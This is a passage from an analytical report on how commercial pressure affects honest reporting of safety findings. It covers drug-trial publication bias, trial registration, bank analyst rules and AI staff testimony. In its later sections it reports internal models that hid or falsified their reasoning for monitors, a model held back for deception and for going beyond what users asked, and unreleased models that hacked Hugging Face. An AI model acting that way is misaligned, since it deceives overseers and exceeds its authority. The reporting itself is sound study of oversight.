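Some critics think medical affairs is a form of marketing. *What did the scientific literature learn from internal company documents*, a review, uses the term "ghost-management" for the way companies steer research, journal articles and medical education behind the scenes. If the critics are right, a separate medical department may even help sales, because doctors are more likely to trust a scientist than a sales representative. Parke-Davis seems to have relied on that trust when it told its liaisons to pose as researchers.

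Parke-Davis also influenced what doctors read. It hired two medical communication companies, which planned articles on unapproved uses of Neurontin and paid clinicians to work with ghostwriters, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*. Researchers later matched seven published articles to this sponsorship, of which four were favourable to the drug and three were neutral. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Neurontin Litigation Documents*, insurers and others who had paid for Neurontin alleged in a later case that Pfizer kept planting marketing messages in journal articles after the 2004 settlement.

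In the profession's defense, Laybourne and colleagues write that medical staff should meet doctors for scientific exchange or education, not to influence what they buy. But they also write that good governance of medical work strengthens a company's focus on its business objectives, so the department still has an interest in sales. A commercial motive does not make an answer wrong, and the manufacturer may know the data on a rare side effect better than anyone else. The critics' evidence is stronger on motives than on how often medical departments mislead doctors, since most of the internal documents come from lawsuits over a handful of drugs.

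Companies and their lawyers make the opposite complaint, that strict separation can keep useful information from people who need it. The FDA accepts that a doctor whose patient has tried every approved treatment has good reason to ask about an unapproved one. Insurers often want one presentation covering both the science and the cost, according to Porzio, Bromberg & Newman, and no single department may be able to give it. The Vioxx case partly supports this complaint, because Merck's rule that representatives refer questions about VIGOR to medical services helped delay bad news.

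Defenders of separation can reply that a referred doctor waits a short time and then speaks to someone who knows the evidence instead of a salesperson. The FDA also cites reviews which found that company-funded studies tend to favour the company's product, so even published research needs careful explanation. A company that could freely promote unapproved uses would also have less reason to test them. Warner-Lambert chose not to seek approval for Neurontin's other uses because it feared that approval would help cheap generic copies compete with a successor drug it was developing.

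Untested uses can also kill people. Doctors once prescribed drugs to heart attack survivors for minor heart rhythm problems, believing this would help them live longer. When a controlled trial tested this, patients on the drugs died at about two and a half times the rate of those on placebo.

These arguments mostly concern claims that a drug works, so they give a company little reason to stop its sales representatives from passing on a warning. A firewall could let anyone at the company report a danger but only medical staff discuss an unapproved benefit.

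## Measured effects of registration, disclosure and separation

The Vioxx files don't show how often other drug companies did the same things. To find out, researchers need a second record of the same studies that the companies could not edit. The FDA has one for medicines sold in the United States. A company seeking approval for a drug must give the agency the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the failures. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so the company cannot later hide the trial or quietly change its main question.

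### Antidepressants in the FDA's files

In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, with any journal articles on the same trials. The review *Reporting bias in medical research* gives the counts. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals published only 14 of these, and 11 of the 14 were presented as positive.

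Of the 51 published antidepressant trials, 48 (94 percent) appeared successful in print. Of all the trials in the FDA's files, 51 percent had succeeded. The published articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. The share of trials with published results varied widely by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that every trial of fluoxetine (Prozac) had published results, while 67 percent of the bupropion trials did not. Without the FDA's files, researchers would have had trouble learning that the 23 unpublished trials existed.

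These counts do not show who was responsible. Journals may have rejected some negative papers, and some companies may have sincerely believed a trial failed because of how it was run. Neither explanation accounts for the 11 trials that were published as successes, because someone had to write those articles that way. Antidepressants may be an unusually bad case. Similar comparisons for schizophrenia and anxiety drugs found less distortion (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*).

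### Company-funded studies and the rest

A broader method is to compare studies companies paid for with studies they did not. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

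In a Cochrane review, company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. Their conclusions also matched their own results less often. The review had only four papers on harmful effects, and the ratio for those could have been anywhere from 0.64 to 2.93. The evidence on sponsorship's effect is therefore much stronger for claims that a product works than for claims that it is safe.

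Companies may mostly pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed, which would raise their success rate without any bias. Company-funded studies did as well as others on the standard checks of trial quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so poor technique does not seem to explain their higher success rate. If the difference is bias, it probably comes from choices those checks do not cover, such as comparing the product with a weak rival drug.

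The pattern has continued in more recent research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92 percent of 303 trials with only company funding favoured the sponsor, compared with 80 percent of 106 trials with mixed funding. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so both figures are likely to be higher than for trials in general. Publishing the full trial plan made no detectable difference. Ninety percent of trials with a public plan favoured the sponsor, compared with 84 percent of those without one.

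### Registering trials in advance

Researchers register a trial by entering it in a public database before they report the results. The entry names the primary outcome, the measure used to judge whether the treatment worked. Without this commitment, a team can report only its best result, and a company can do the same with safety tests. A useless treatment has about a 2.5 percent chance of showing a statistically significant benefit on a single measure, but about a 22 percent chance on at least one of ten independent measures.

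Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000 without prior registration, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 trials registered and then published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8 percent) did.

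Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If their researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, between 48 and 56 percent of the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier rate. This is the study's best evidence that naming the outcome in advance made a difference.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several rival explanations. Placebo comparisons were about as common in both periods, so the later drugs were not tested against stronger alternatives. Companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less room to improve outcomes further, and the institute had become much more involved in designing and running the trials.

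The drop does not seem to be due to the earlier trials relying more on indirect measures such as blood pressure and the width of arteries. Among the listed trials that measured deaths or illness directly, roughly 7 of the 14 early ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

A bigger problem is that 18 of the 25 registered trials started before ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, opened in 2000. Researchers must have registered these 18 partway through, so registration may have held them to a choice of outcome but could not have influenced their original plans. The 8 percent rate is also low even for big trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28 percent) significantly favoured the treatment. Something besides registration probably contributed to the fall, and Kaplan and Irvin say their design cannot show cause.

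The heart study also had no independent record of what the trials had found. Turner and colleagues had one when they repeated their antidepressant comparison with four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. By then many medical journals required trial registration, and a 2007 law required it for many trials. In the table, open reporting means that a journal article's conclusion about whether the trial had succeeded matched the FDA's. The effect sizes are the average advantage over placebo divided by the spread in patients' scores.

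| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Median number of patients in a trial | 148 | 440 |
| Negative trials reported openly | 4 of 37 (11%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Effect size in the FDA's data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The count of negative trials for the older drugs is 37 in the later paper and 36 in the 2008 paper because the two classify one trial differently. Journals reported nearly all the positive trials openly in both periods, so the improvement came from the negative ones. The exaggeration of the drugs' effects halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. As a share of the effect in the FDA's data, the exaggeration fell less, from about 32 percent to 21 percent, because the newer drugs also had a smaller effect.

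Among the newer trials, eight of the 15 negative ones have a registry number, and all eight were published in journals, six with the negative result reported openly. Of the seven without a number, six were never published. This comparison is among newer trials only, so a general change in attitudes over the years explains the difference less easily. But five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone, and a single decision by its developers could explain why all five are missing. Those five may also date from before companies routinely registered their trials.

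Registration did not prevent softening. Two registered trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, failed and appeared only in a joint article that announced a positive result. Turner and colleagues combined the two results as the FDA had reported them and found no significant benefit. The article obtained a significant benefit by departing from the planned method of handling patients who dropped out. It gave the separate, negative results on the fifth page of the results section and left them out of the abstract.

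Turner and colleagues acknowledge that lawsuits and publicity about hidden antidepressant trials could have improved reporting even without new rules. Their sample is small, and trials from the same company are not independent. They also studied only whether the drugs worked, not whether journals reported side effects honestly. In earlier work on the older drugs, they found that articles often reported serious side effects incompletely.

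### A disclosure law without fines

The 2007 law also required many trial sponsors to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the main outcome. This requirement applied whether or not a journal accepted the paper, so in principle it directly addressed the suppression of results. Detailed rules took effect only in 2017, and the first results under those rules were due in January 2018.

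DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial in the registry that they could identify as due by September 2019. Of 4,209 trials, 41 percent had results submitted on time and 64 percent had results submitted at all. The on-time share had stopped rising in July 2018. The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial, and full enforcement could have raised over $4 billion. DeVito and colleagues found no record of any fine. The agency told them it preferred voluntary compliance.

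The odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and about 12 times as high for the most experienced sponsors as for the least experienced. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31 percent reported on time. Much of the missing information therefore probably reflects a lack of staff and routine, not a wish to protect sales. However, once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, as would be expected if they had good systems for posting results but deliberately held back a smaller number.

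DeVito and colleagues measured compliance, so their study cannot show whether the law reduced distortion. They also did not look for results that sponsors had published elsewhere. According to earlier research they cite, the results that sponsors post are often more complete than the journal articles, so the law's main weakness seems to be that many sponsors ignore it.

Reporting may have improved somewhat since. An internal analysis by the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6 percent of the studies that the law very likely covers, compared with 36 percent in the 2019 study, although the two used different methods. In March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, again asking for voluntary compliance.

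Registration is also incomplete. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* reports that researchers at seven universities had registered only 64 percent of 1,091 trials in advance. In 2004 a committee of leading medical journal editors encouraged registration by announcing that they would stop publishing unregistered trials, and the next year registrations rose by 73 percent in five months. Unlike the reporting law, which researchers could ignore without penalty, the editors' policy put publication at risk.

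### Separating bank analysts from bankers

No study has measured how drug companies' answers to doctors changed after the companies separated medical and sales staff. The nearest test comes from investment banks, which employ analysts to tell the public which shares to buy and also earn fees from the companies that issue those shares. A negative rating can lose the bank a client. Like an evaluator at an AI company, the analyst is an employee whose honest opinion may hurt a colleague's business.

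After the internet bubble burst, US authorities accused banks of publishing slanted ratings to please clients. New rules for almost every securities firm took effect in July 2002. *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* (Madureira, 2004) reports that the rules limited contact between analysts and bankers, banned pay tied to particular deals, and stopped companies from reviewing draft reports about themselves except to check facts.

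Ten large banks signed the Global Research Analyst Settlement in 2003, and two more joined in 2004. The first ten had to pay a total of $1.4 billion. The settlement required the banks to put analysts and bankers in physically separate departments and give the analysts their own lawyers. A chaperone had to be present whenever the two groups communicated.

Madureira found that, before the rules, a bank that had recently sold a company's shares had 50 percent higher odds than other banks of rating them optimistically. If other banks had a 60 percent chance of giving such a rating, that bank's chance would be about 69 percent. The difference largely disappeared after the rules took effect. Some of the wider change in ratings was relabelling, because analysts had been using "hold" for shares they thought investors should sell.

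Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) confirmed in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* that business ties no longer made an optimistic rating more likely. But analysts at banks with such ties were still reluctant to give pessimistic ratings. Optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ratings became more common and less informative. Overall, the recommendations were less informative than before. This may be partly because many firms had moved from five rating levels to three, which removed the distinction between a "strong buy" and an ordinary "buy".

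Share prices had also crashed, which would have made many analysts more pessimistic under any rules. To account for this, *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) compared each rating with the median rating for the same share. It then measured how much more favourable ratings were from analysts whose banks did business with the company than from other analysts, from 1998 to 2009, at the 12 banks in the settlement and at others.

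At the 12 banks, the bias fell by as much as 81 percent after the settlement and was gone by the end of the period. It stayed strong at the other banks, which were subject only to the industry-wide rules. Larocque (2017) reports that the bias remaining at the 12 banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, while new analysts showed none. That would fit Moore and colleagues' idea that people defend their earlier leniency, though the banks may also have changed how they hired and trained analysts.

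The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after study. But unlike the other banks, the 12 faced stricter separation, large penalties and bad publicity, and had a documented record that regulators could use against them if they reoffended. Corwin and colleagues attribute the result to the more serious consequences the banks expected for biased research. The stricter separation may also have contributed, and they cannot distinguish the two effects with their data.

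Researchers also disagree about how much the bias harmed investors. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts’ Conflicts Matter*, found that the market recognised the conflict and discounted the ratings properly, even during the bubble. Madureira found that investors discounted them only partly. Analysts later also showed enthusiasm by naming some shares as "top picks". *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* finds that these were more useful than ordinary buy ratings but also more likely to be shares in clients of the analyst's bank. Unlike members of the public, professional investors could tell the good picks from the bad.

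In December 2025 the SEC announced in *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) that it had agreed to end the settlement's remaining requirements. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chair, objected, especially to losing the chaperones. Robert Cook, who heads FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulatory body, defends the decision in *Time to Move On*. He argues that a newer FINRA rule covers over 250 other firms as well, and still bars bankers from reviewing draft research, supervising analysts or influencing their pay. He also notes that in 2014 analysts at several settlement banks broke the rules on soliciting business despite the extra requirements. Cook is right that the settlement had limits, but the industry-wide rules that Corwin and colleagues studied had the same aims and did little. Nobody has yet measured whether the newer rule, without the settlement's extra requirements, works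 better than they did.

### Which remedy has the best record

Registration has the best measured record for keeping unwelcome test results from disappearing. The evidence comes from two sets of trials, and in one of them researchers could check the published version against the FDA's copy. Registration's effect is far from proven, because it arrived along with the disclosure law, lawsuits and a change in attitudes. Mandatory disclosure might work as well or better if regulators enforced it, but the main finding so far is that many sponsors miss deadlines when nobody fines them.

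The bank settlement produced the largest change and had the best comparison group. Separation alone can't explain the change, because firms with similar rules but no penalties stayed biased. The Gujarat audit trial also combined independence with checks and a financial reward for accuracy. A company that only changes its reporting structure should expect a smaller effect than either of these.

An AI company could do the equivalent of registration by recording a plan for each safety evaluation before running it, including the model version, the number of attempts and the score that would require more safeguards. Someone outside the company would need to receive the plan and then all the results, as the FDA does with drug trials. This would make it much harder to drop a bad run or repeat it until it passed. It would not fix a test that was too easy from the start, and it would help little when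 an evaluator has to judge whether an alarming score is real. Those decisions are more like rating a stock than counting heart attacks, so the evidence from the banks is more relevant to them.

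## What AI company staff have reported

Researchers studying drug companies could use court archives and FDA files. Far less such material is available for AI companies, so much of what outsiders know about pressure on safety findings comes from current and former employees. Some describe launch dates that cut testing short. Others say that managers discouraged research on certain topics or held back the results. A few describe pressure on wording, and the oldest example of this is the best documented.

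### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a step to its review of scientists' papers. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before working on certain subjects, such as software that analyses faces or sorts people by race, gender or politics. Eight current and former employees said this was in addition to the usual check for trade secrets and similar problems. Reuters also drew on internal web pages about the policy and on correspondence between authors and reviewers.

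A senior Google manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation software, which chooses what people see next on services such as YouTube, to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding the real challenges. Reuters compared a draft with the published paper. The draft raised concerns that the software could spread disinformation, produce unfair results and polarise politics, while the published version said that it could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The researchers had also removed every mention of Google's products.

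Another paper showed that language models can repeat personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Its authors and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. The paper kept its technical result, but the authors removed a discussion of how such leaks might break copyright and privacy law. A lawyer could have had a good reason for that cut, since computer scientists are not experts on what is illegal, but the discussion was also the part most likely to worry a regulator.

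In December 2020, four Google researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, said they believed Google was starting to interfere with studies of technology's harms. Google declined to comment. Timnit Gebru, the team's other leader, had left that month in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper dwelt on harms without discussing work to reduce them. In February 2021, Google fired Mitchell and accused her of moving confidential documents out of the company.

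The two versions of the recommendation paper are unusually good evidence because a reader can see what changed without relying on anyone's memory. But no product launch depended on these research papers.

### Two departures from OpenAI

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems smarter than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the company never delivered it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

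Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, which is a reason for some caution about his complaint, but Altman did not dispute it. A team without enough computing power runs fewer experiments, so some findings are never made, even if nobody suppresses results.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it and the world were for much more capable AI, left that October. The headline of Meyer's *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (2024) presented his resignation as one of a series. His explanation was milder than Leike's. He wrote that so many people now reviewed what OpenAI put out that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He accepted that a company can reasonably limit what its staff publish and had helped write OpenAI's rules on this, but the limits had become too much for him. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision to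 do policy research outside industry.

Brundage did not accuse anyone of changing a result. He later became the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, so he now has a professional interest in promoting outside checks. In 2024 he had less reason to exaggerate, and his signed criticism included points in the company's favour.

### Less time for testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the team that ran the tests told the newspaper that one week had been enough to finish them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and was not the best way to do it. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had not cut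 corners, though the launch had been stressful.

Both sides in this case agree that testing took a week, but they disagree about whether that was enough. Checking that the team completed every test on its list can't settle the disagreement.

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that it had become less thorough and that staff and outside groups now had days for work that used to take months. Some testers of the then-upcoming o3 model had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months.

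OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation could explain much of the reduction in testing time, since a computer can run thousands of known questions overnight. But it is less able to replace the weeks people spend trying things nobody has thought of before, which seem to have produced the late discoveries about GPT-4.

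Most of the eight people were anonymous, but the newspaper also raised two complaints that readers could compare with published documents. The first concerned OpenAI's statement that it would train special versions of its models to see how dangerous a determined user could make them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, said the public deserved to know if the company was not following through. The second was that OpenAI tested early versions of models and then released later ones. The company answered that the versions were "basically identical". If so, briefly repeating the main tests on the final version would have shown it.

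David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. According to a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and does not take the care he thinks necessary. He objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants and airlines.

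A longer summary in Chinese, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, gives some of Robinson's examples. In more than three years, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down. In one incident that year, a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but training continued for two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. He wrote that staff were too busy sprinting to think much about large changes.

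OpenAI's spokesperson said the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes Robinson describing his former colleagues as smart people who "try to make good choices". He does not accuse them of bad faith. His description fits Moore and colleagues' account of professionals who drift under pressure without deciding to mislead anyone. At least in Reuters's summary, Robinson does not say that anyone altered the 12 reports.

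### Studies with unwelcome conclusions

Pressure on research topics is harder to see than a launch date because it can keep papers from being published. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible economic harms, such as lost jobs. Its sources, four anonymous people close to the company's economic research team, said this reluctance had contributed to at least two departures, including that of the economist Tom Cunningham in September. They said Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for OpenAI. Cunningham declined to comment to Wired.

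Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the departure in an internal memo obtained by Wired. He wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, because it also puts AI into the world, should "build the solutions" as well as point out problems. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had widened its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, and that the team's rigorous work covers disruption as well as benefits.

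The memo proves that there was a dispute and that a senior executive took it seriously, but not that anyone blocked a particular paper. Kwon's position is reasonable for a company deciding how to spend its money, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether a run of favorable findings reflects the economy or the company's choice of subjects. Economic research is not safety evaluation, but if managers expect a solution to accompany each problem, a safety team that finds a problem it cannot yet fix would also have to wait to report it.

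Researchers at Meta said lawyers took part in research before there was anything to publish. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former employees had given Congress documents about the company's studies of children in virtual reality. Four of them alleged that after another employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research on harm to teenagers in 2021, Meta's lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on young people's safety. According to the documents, the company suggested that researchers could limit risk by involving lawyers, so that legal privilege might cover the work, or by describing their findings more vaguely and avoiding terms such as "illegal".

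Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee under their own names. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said strangers in virtual reality had sexually propositioned his little brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said a manager ordered the team to delete the recording and the written notes.

Meta called the allegations a few examples stitched together to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said that privacy law can require it to delete data on children under 13. That might well explain the deleted recording, but it is a weaker explanation for the advice to write vaguely. The number of approvals does not show how many proposals Meta turned down or what lawyers removed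 from the studies it approved.

Outsiders learned what Merck's scientists knew about Vioxx because the company had to hand over their memos and analyses. If lawyers take part in a study from the beginning, a company may be able to claim legal privilege and keep similar papers out of court.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, and The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1. The Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, as relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes a spokesperson who said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established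 company procedures". The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct.

A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied wrongdoing, but their explanations differ.

Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during the investigation of an incident that summer. In the incident, unreleased OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The letter describes the investigation as unprecedented, with OpenAI developing its policies as it went along. Korbak says he made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time.

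Mikita Balesni was in talks to get several companies to agree to preserve a safety measure, the monitoring of models' written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check it for signs of misbehaviour, but newer models may reason in ways that monitors cannot follow. Balesni says that board members and senior executives knew about the talks, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

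Jasmine Wang's case seems unrelated to outside organisations. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. The letter says that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and that the department failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

None of them denies that there were contacts with outsiders or that Wang opened the email. The dispute is about what the rules allowed at the time. To judge it, an outsider would need the policies in force that summer and the findings of OpenAI's investigation. Korbak and colleagues do not say which organisation the company meant. METR is an obvious candidate, given Korbak's role and their fear that OpenAI will use the firings to end its work with METR, but that is an inference.

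Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relays reports by TechCrunch and CNBC, says that OpenAI defended the firings on October 9. The company accused the three researchers of a "significant breach of trust" and said that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. Korbak and colleagues say that talking to outside experts was part of their job, and they do not claim to have been whistleblowers. Other people have treated them as whistleblowers. Koch argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings show the danger of letting AI companies police themselves, though Koch's job is to help AI whistleblowers. Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

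That makes the case more important for safety reporting than an ordinary leak would be, because outside evaluators depend on employees to explain how a test worked or where to look. Korbak and colleagues write that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI had just fired them, so they are not neutral witnesses to the mood there, and the company could be right about the misconduct even if the firings did frighten people. Either way, researchers who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably say less to outsiders. What Korbak and colleagues feared about METR has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations whose staff would begin assessments inside the company.

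There had been a similar case in April 2024, when OpenAI fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that he had shared a document of safety ideas with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He had also annoyed managers by sending the board a memo on weak security. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his departure. Balesni's defence in 2026 is close to Aschenbrenner's, which suggests either that OpenAI had not made the rule clear enough for its safety staff to follow in two and a half years, or that they knew the rule and thought it too strict.

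### What insiders told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which Axios published on November 24, has the largest group of sources. More than two dozen people told Mills that the two companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew what a release would involve said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

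Mills describes the two dozen sources as familiar with the internal debates, but some were outside the companies, so it is unclear how many were employees. The article cites no internal document. The accusation about profits is a prediction, and nobody in the article describes an executive overruling a safety finding for money.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. It had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* the week before that stricter requirements were already slowing them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's pause on general releases became public six days after the article. The pause supports the employees' claims about the danger and counts against their fears about the executives,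 at least for now.

Researchers also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Even an evaluator completely independent of the sales team could report a false result if the model had deceived them.

### When the findings prevailed

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October as planned. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that tests had found what the company considered high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), calls the decision a delay and says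 that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced the concerns.

This is strong evidence that a safety finding at OpenAI can override a launch date. The company called off a release that was only weeks away and gave a reason that reflected badly on its product. It confirmed the decision after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so this does not look like a publicity stunt.

Still, the decision may have been easier than most. OpenAI was under scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident. Its announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies faced pressure to show they were accountable. Customers would also have noticed the defect. According to Beaumont, the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which is useful in a product that works by itself, but businesses do not want software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A better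 test of independence would be a danger that paying customers never see, such as a model helping one user in a million with a biological weapon.

OpenAI's handling of the earlier GPT-6 Astra is less clear-cut. On August 7, the company warned that the model's hacking abilities might be critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On August 18, OpenAI described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* how it was strengthening security, monitoring and research on alignment, which means getting models to act as people intend. It released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the warning. By then it had concluded that the model did reach the critical level, as it stated near the top of its *Safety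 overview* (2026).

The finding changed how OpenAI released Astra but did not prevent the release, and the company told the public plainly what it had found. It is an open question whether 27 days was enough to build and test the new protections, and staff had raised the same question about GPT-4o and o3.

Korbak and colleagues, the fired researchers, also give OpenAI some credit. They write that they could disagree openly and raise safety concerns until they were dismissed, and they count the Hugging Face investigation among their proudest achievements. They had little reason to invent this favorable account, since they had a grievance against the company.

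### How much weight the testimony can bear

Anonymous sources are common in this field because people can lose their jobs for talking to reporters. The reporter usually knows who the sources are and what they could have seen, but readers cannot tell whether eight sources watched eight separate tests or all heard about the same one. This matters less when a document supports their accounts. The two versions of Google's paper are the strongest evidence here. Kwon's memo is weaker because it gives one side's view of a dispute, and the Axios article relies on what people said.

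A company's denial should be read with the same care. When OpenAI denied the Financial Times's report that it had split up its catastrophic-risk team, the two sides were describing the same reorganisation. TNW pointed out that nobody disputed that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risks.

Reporters also hear mostly from people who are unhappy. Suppose two companies have 3,000 employees each, and 2 percent of employees at the first and 20 percent at the second think managers mistreat safety findings. That makes 60 critics at the first company and 600 at the second, so a reporter who needs two dozen could find them at either one and write much the same article. Satisfied employees have little reason to call a newspaper, and if they praise their employer in public, readers will suspect them of protecting their jobs or their shares.

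There is some evidence that worry extends beyond a few former employees. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition about the speed of AI development, which is far more people than any reporter has quoted. But a person can want the whole industry to slow down and still think their own company reports its findings honestly.

Pay and contracts discourage employees from criticising their companies. Employees receive much of their pay in shares, so a scandal could cost them a large part of their savings. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, risking shares worth about $1.7 million. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares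 and that the clause should not have existed. The company then released former employees from the promise. That July Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

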